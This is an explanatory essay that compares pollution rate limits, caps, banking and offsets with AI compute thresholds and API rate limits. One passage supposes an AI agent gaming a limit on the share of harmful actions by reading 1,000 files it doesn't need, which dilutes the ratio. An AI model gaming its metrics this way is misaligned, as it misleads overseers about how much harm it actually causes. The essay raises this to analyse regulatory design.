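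Air-quality standards limit the concentration of a pollutant, averaged over a stated time. EPA's *NAAQS Table* lists a health-based limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre on the annual mean of fine particles, averaged over three years. A daily limit of 35 applies to the 98th percentile of the year's days, also averaged over three years. The seven or so worst days of each year therefore don't count toward the daily limit, however bad they are. Value-at-risk ignores the severity of the worst outcomes in the same way. The annual mean includes those days, but a single day at 1,000 micrograms would raise it by less than 3.

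EPA's *Clean Power Plan* (2015) offered US states a choice between an intensity limit and a cap on carbon dioxide from power plants. The intensity limits were 1,305 pounds per megawatt-hour for existing, mostly coal-fired plants and 771 for existing combined-cycle gas plants. EPA calls this form "rate-based", although the rate is per megawatt-hour, not per hour. A state could instead adopt a cap in tons, which EPA calculated from the state's intensity target, as the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Clean Power Plan* (2015) explains. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and EPA repealed it in 2019, so it never took effect.

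A limit on total emissions was easier to check than a limit on intensity, because a state only had to add up the smokestack emissions its plants reported. Under an intensity limit, the state also had to adjust the figures for renewable power and energy savings, and to verify the credits for these if plants traded them across state lines.

### Less per unit, more in total

A regulator can convert a limit on emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output) into a limit on total emissions, but the two are equivalent only if output matches the regulator's forecast. Suppose a state generates 100 million megawatt-hours and emits 1,500 pounds per megawatt-hour, for a total of 75 million tons. If it cuts the intensity by 20 percent, to 1,200 pounds, while generation grows by half, the total rises to 90 million tons. In general, cutting the intensity by a fraction x lowers the total only if output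 grows by less than x/(1 − x), which is 25 percent here.

Output may even grow because of the limit. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) analyzed fuel standards of the kind that California was then planning, which limit the average carbon emissions per unit of energy. With a high-carbon fuel H and a low-carbon fuel L, the standard is

(b_H q_H + b_L q_L) / (q_H + q_L) ≤ σ,

where b is a fuel's emissions per unit of energy, q is the amount sold and σ is the limit. Producers can comply by selling less of H or more of L. The standard therefore works like a tax on H and a subsidy for L, even though L also causes emissions. The following numbers illustrate how the total can rise under a limit of 9:

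| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Units of H, with emissions of 10 each | 100 | 90 |
| Units of L, with emissions of 6 each | 10 | 30 |
| Emissions per unit of energy | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Total emissions | 1,060 | 1,080 |

Holland and colleagues prove that such an increase is possible, but their simulation of American gasoline and ethanol found it unlikely. With one set of parameters, a 10 percent cut in intensity reduced emissions by 45 percent. Their stronger practical objection is the cost, which ranged from $307 to $2,272 per ton avoided for a 10 percent cut. The same reduction cost $60 to $868 per ton under a standard that divides emissions by past energy production rather than current production. That standard amounts to a cap on emissions, because past production is a fixed number.

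They extend their argument to any policy that regulates a rate when its real target is a level. A school that has to raise the share of pupils who pass a test, for example, can keep weak pupils from taking it. An AI agent could similarly exploit a limit on the share of harmful actions. If 20 of its 1,000 actions are harmful, it can halve the share by reading 1,000 files it doesn't need. A developer can also lower the share honestly and still cause more harm. If the share of harmful answers falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but customers ask a hundred times as many questions, the number of harmful answers rises tenfold.

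### Pollution that fades and pollution that stays

Let Sₜ be the amount of a pollutant in the air at step t, eₜ the new emissions and k the share that wind, rain or chemistry removes in each step. Then

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)Sₜ + eₜ.

If emissions stay at a rate e and a fraction k of the pollutant disperses each hour, the amount in the air settles at e/k. For example, if a factory emits 10 kilograms of smoke an hour and half the smoke in the air disperses every hour, the air around it never holds more than 20 kilograms, however long the factory runs. A rate limit is therefore enough to keep the concentration down. Carbon monoxide from traffic behaves roughly like this, and EPA limits it to an average of 9 parts per million over eight hours and 35 over one hour.

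If k is 0, the amount in the air is the sum of all past emissions, and only a cap on the total limits it. Carbon dioxide is close to this case for climate policy, because much of what people emit stays in the air for centuries. For intermediate values of k, S is a discounted sum of past emissions, with a weight of 1 on the latest and less on earlier ones. Discounting past harm this way is right when the harm actually fades.

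An annual cap that never changes is a rate limit over a longer period. The sulfur cap would permit 89.5 million tons in a decade and as much again in the next. A cap that shrinks to zero limits the total for all time. If it starts at 100 tons, it permits 1,300 tons in total if it falls by 4 tons each year, and 2,550 if it falls by 2.

The EU Emissions Trading System sets a shrinking cap on carbon dioxide from power plants and factories. According to S&P Global, the cap now falls by 4.3 percent a year, which would bring it to zero around 2040. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the decline to 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, so that plants would still receive allowances in the 2040s. Because the extra emissions stay in the air, slowing the decline is equivalent to raising the budget for total emissions.

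### Two horizons for radiation

Radiation protection limits both the dose a worker accumulates over several years and the dose in any single year. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, which presents the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, gives a limit for workers of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over defined five-year periods, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A worker can therefore receive 50 mSv in each of two years if the other three years in the period add nothing.

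"Defined periods" are calendar windows, so a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) is stricter. It allows 20 mSv in any single year, or up to 50 in special circumstances if the authorities permit it. Even then, the average over any five consecutive years must not exceed 20, which rules out 200 mSv in four years. Neither rule sets a lifetime limit, so a worker could receive 800 mSv over 40 years at 20 mSv a year.

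The same idea applied to the test runs could allow 100 units of harm in any 10,000 steps and 50 in any 1,000:

| Test run | First violation of the long limit | First violation of the short limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | never | never |
| Early burst | step 100 | step 50 |
| Late burst | step 10,100 | step 10,050 |
| Thinning | never | never |
| Rare harm | second accident within 10,000 steps | first accident |

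Employers must keep radiation doses under the legal limit, justify each source of exposure, and reduce doses further where they reasonably can. An AI agent with a damage budget has no comparable incentive to stay below it unless its designer also rewards unused budget. The dose limits don't apply to patients' medical care, because a strict limit could prevent a scan or therapy that does the patient more good than harm.

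### Trading, saving and offsetting

A tradable cap limits total pollution but not where it occurs. If one plant buys the allowances of nine others, the total stays the same, but people living nearby may breathe ten times as much sulfur dioxide. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* therefore forbids a plant from exceeding the limits that protect public health, however many allowances it holds.

Carbon dioxide does no local harm at ordinary concentrations, but the smokestacks that emit it also release soot, so it matters where a carbon market allows emissions. Studies of California's market have reached different conclusions about who breathes the soot. *Carbon Trading, Co-pollutants, and Environmental Equity* (Cushing and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the regulated plants emitted more greenhouse gas in the market's first years than before. *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*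 (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2023) compared regulated with unregulated plants and found that the market narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged neighborhoods and others. The second result is better evidence about the market's effect, because emissions can also rise when the economy grows. A damage budget shared by a fleet of robots also doesn't control where harm occurs, so all the damage could fall on one customer. Radiation rules average the skin dose over one square centimetre so that unexposed skin can't offset a burn.

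*Banking* lets a plant save unused allowances for later. As Holland and colleagues note, plants usually can't borrow from future years, so for every year k the rule is

e₁ + … + eₖ ≤ A₁ + … + Aₖ,

where eᵢ is the amount emitted in year i and Aᵢ the number of allowances issued. The sum on the right is a budget that grows every year. Banking gives plants a reason to cut emissions early, but it also lets them exceed a later year's cap. American power plants emitted about 10.6 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 2001, more than that year's allowances covered, and used saved ones for the rest. By 2008, according to EPA's *Power Plants Continue to Decrease SO2 Emissions* (2009), they were down to 7.6 million, already below the cap for 2010.

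The EU carbon market has a large bank of unused allowances. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* puts the surplus for 2025 at 1,023,494,202 allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. The EU responds by auctioning fewer new allowances. EcoPolitic's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* reports that 190,494,202 will go into a reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. The reserve started 2026 with 400 million allowances, and any above that number had been cancelled. The European Commission has proposed ending these cancellations.

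With harm, an unlimited bank would permit a late burst, so the saved balance would need an upper bound, as a battery's charge has.

*Offsets* let a plant exceed its allowances by paying for a reduction outside the cap, for example by paying a landowner not to cut down a forest. The reduction is real only if the owner would otherwise have cut down the forest. This is the inaction baseline again, which nobody can measure, and the people who estimate it often earn money from a high estimate. *Systematic Assessment of the Achieved Emission Reductions of Carbon Crediting Projects* (Probst et al., 2024) estimates that less than 16 percent of the credits from the projects it examined represent real reductions. At that rate, emitting 100 extra tons against offsets would raise total emissions by more than 84 tons. In its July proposal, the Commission nevertheless considers international credits from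 2036, worth up to 2 percent of additional emissions. Their effect will depend on whether the promised "high-integrity" standard excludes projects whose reductions are not real.

### Compute thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws are already based on a cumulative total, the number of computer operations used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

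The threshold triggers additional duties but is not a cap, so a developer may exceed it by any amount. One duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this duty also applies to a planned model that its developer expects to pass the threshold.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two ways to estimate the total. The hardware-based approach uses the number of chips, their speed, the share of their capacity in use and the training time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity, reach 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. The architecture-based approach uses the model's design. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each training token, so a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about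 17 trillion tokens.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to be that large.

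If regulators apply this rule to each modification separately, small modifications can add up to a large one without triggering it, as with any per-step rule. Suppose three companies in turn each add 30 percent of the compute that went into the model they received. The total then more than doubles, since 1.3³ ≈ 2.2, but no company adds more than a third. Counting the compute added across the whole chain would close this gap.

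A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as technology improves. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the figure reflects 2023 technology and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The law allows the threshold to change in response to better algorithms and hardware, but the July text still sets it at 10²⁵.

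Training compute also doesn't measure how much people use a model. A model just below the threshold may serve 100 million people, far more than a model well above it that is never released. The EU's Joint Research Centre has studied a model's reach as another criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute, including later fine-tuning and other major modifications. Developers above it that earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition does not add up harm across incidents, so a model that seriously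 injured one person a day in separate incidents would injure 365 people a year without meeting it.

### Rate limits on access to models

AI companies also limit how fast each customer can use a model, for example by setting a maximum number of requests per minute. One common method gives each account a store of up to b permits and adds r new ones per second until the store is full. Each request uses one permit, so the account can make at most

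b + rt

requests in t seconds. With b = 100 and r = 1, this allows 100 requests at once, 3,700 in an hour and 86,500 in a day.

A rate limit on each account helps against harm that depends on volume, such as spam or password guessing, because it gives the company time to notice. It does little when a single answer can do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon. A user with 50 accounts can also make 50 times as many requests. To limit a customer's total use, the company also needs a cap.

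### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Several legal scholars have compared digital harm to pollution, mainly in writing about personal data. *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) proposes reports modeled on environmental impact statements. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2019) compares harmful uses of data to emissions and discusses direct restrictions, taxes and liability as remedies. The comparison is apt in that the people harmed are often not those who profit from the activity.

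But a cap also needs a common unit and a way to measure the total. One ton of sulfur dioxide is chemically the same as another, so plants can trade allowances, and instruments in the smokestack measure the amount. There is no agreed unit for adding a leaked medical record to a wrongly refused loan. Many AI harms also go unnoticed for years or have several causes that no instrument can separate.

Compute can be measured in operations, which is one reason lawmakers use it. Regulators can estimate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the coal it burns, because chemistry largely fixes how much a ton of a given coal releases. The harm per operation isn't fixed in this way. The same model can help design a medicine or write malware, and better algorithms can produce equally dangerous capabilities with less compute. A limit on training compute therefore can't serve as a limit on harm.

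Some AI harms can be counted, such as self-driving car crashes, deleted customer records and money lost to fraud. A regulator could cap each separately without deciding how many deleted records equal one crash. Operators would first have to report every case, as power plants report their emissions.
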